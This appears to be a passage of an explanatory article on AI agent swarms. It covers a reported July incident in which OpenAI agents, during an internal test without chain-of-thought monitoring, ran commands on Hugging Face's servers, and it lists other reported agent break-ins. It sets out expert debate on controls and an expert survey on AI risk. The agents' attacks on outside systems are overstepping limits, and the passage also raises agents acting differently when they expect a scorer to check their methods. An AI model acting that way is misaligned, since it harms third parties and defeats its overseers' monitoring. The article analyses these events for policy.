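Security specialists who spoke to CyberScoop think much of the alarm about agents is exaggerated. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent break-ins seriously, but complains that people use them as an excuse for predictions of doom. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm might build a botnet that could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objects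 that the warning doesn't explain how the botnet would break into computers, survive on them or escape the police.

A model can do harm without copying itself onto the open internet. In July the models stayed on OpenAI's computers while their agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves onto the open internet, because they need what are in effect supercomputers.

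Newport objects to describing the July agents as "civilizations". Models are trained on many stories about rebellious AI, and research suggests that they are more likely to imitate these stories when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. The agents' dramatic remarks are therefore weak evidence that they were plotting.

Baronchelli's earlier essay, *AI: the swarm is here*, agrees that the agents did not awaken, but replies that to coordinate they needed a goal, the right abilities, a weakness to exploit and a way to share information, not consciousness or a commander. A reader of Newport's post adds that talking about agents' beliefs is useful when it leads to testable predictions. For instance, the agents might have behaved quite differently if they had not expected the scorer to check their methods.

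The more practical dispute is whether existing controls are good enough. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. The July case partly supports this view, since better use of familiar controls would have made the attack much harder.

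But the July case also shows how controls can fail together. If five controls each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. OpenAI's failures were not independent. The agents were taking an internal test, so they ran without some of the usual safeguards and without chain-of-thought monitoring, and the package store they shared exposed many sandboxes at once.

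Davenport lists other reported incidents in which OpenAI agents attacked the code-sharing site RubyGems, broke into a German programming site, and entered several Australian government websites.

The sceptics don't necessarily oppose regulation. Newport wants tougher liability, and CyberScoop's specialists criticise the lack of federal oversight and independent review. The best argument for new rules is that companies know about the established controls but don't always use them. That supports making those controls compulsory more than it supports banning swarms.

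### How experts ranked the risk

In late 2025, months before the Hugging Face attack, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, including multi-agent risks. The survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

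Experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts considered one future in which governments and organisations added no new AI safeguards and another in which those bodies took practical, cost-effective measures.

Multi-agent risks did not make the top five for severity. The figures for them below are bounds that follow from the study's overall results.

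| Risk | Average severity, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
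| Multi-agent risks | 3.44 or less | More than 5% | 5–10% |

The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent choosing them. Multi-agent risks were again outside the top five, so at most 21.6 percent chose them.

The experts may still have considered attacks by swarms important. The multi-agent category may cover only part of the danger, since a criminal's swarm would probably count as a cyberattack, and agents that broke into a company by themselves would fit under dangerous capabilities. The percentages are also averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies, and the survey took place before the events that made swarms a public concern.

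The experts thought that developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable but much less responsible. These answers fit well with proposals to make developers test groups of agents, report incidents and pay for damage.

The experts' ratings fit less well with rules for shared environments, because they gave comparatively little responsibility to companies that provide computing and data infrastructure. The July attack depended on a package store and a rented cloud sandbox, so the owners of such systems may be able to prevent more harm than the ratings suggest.
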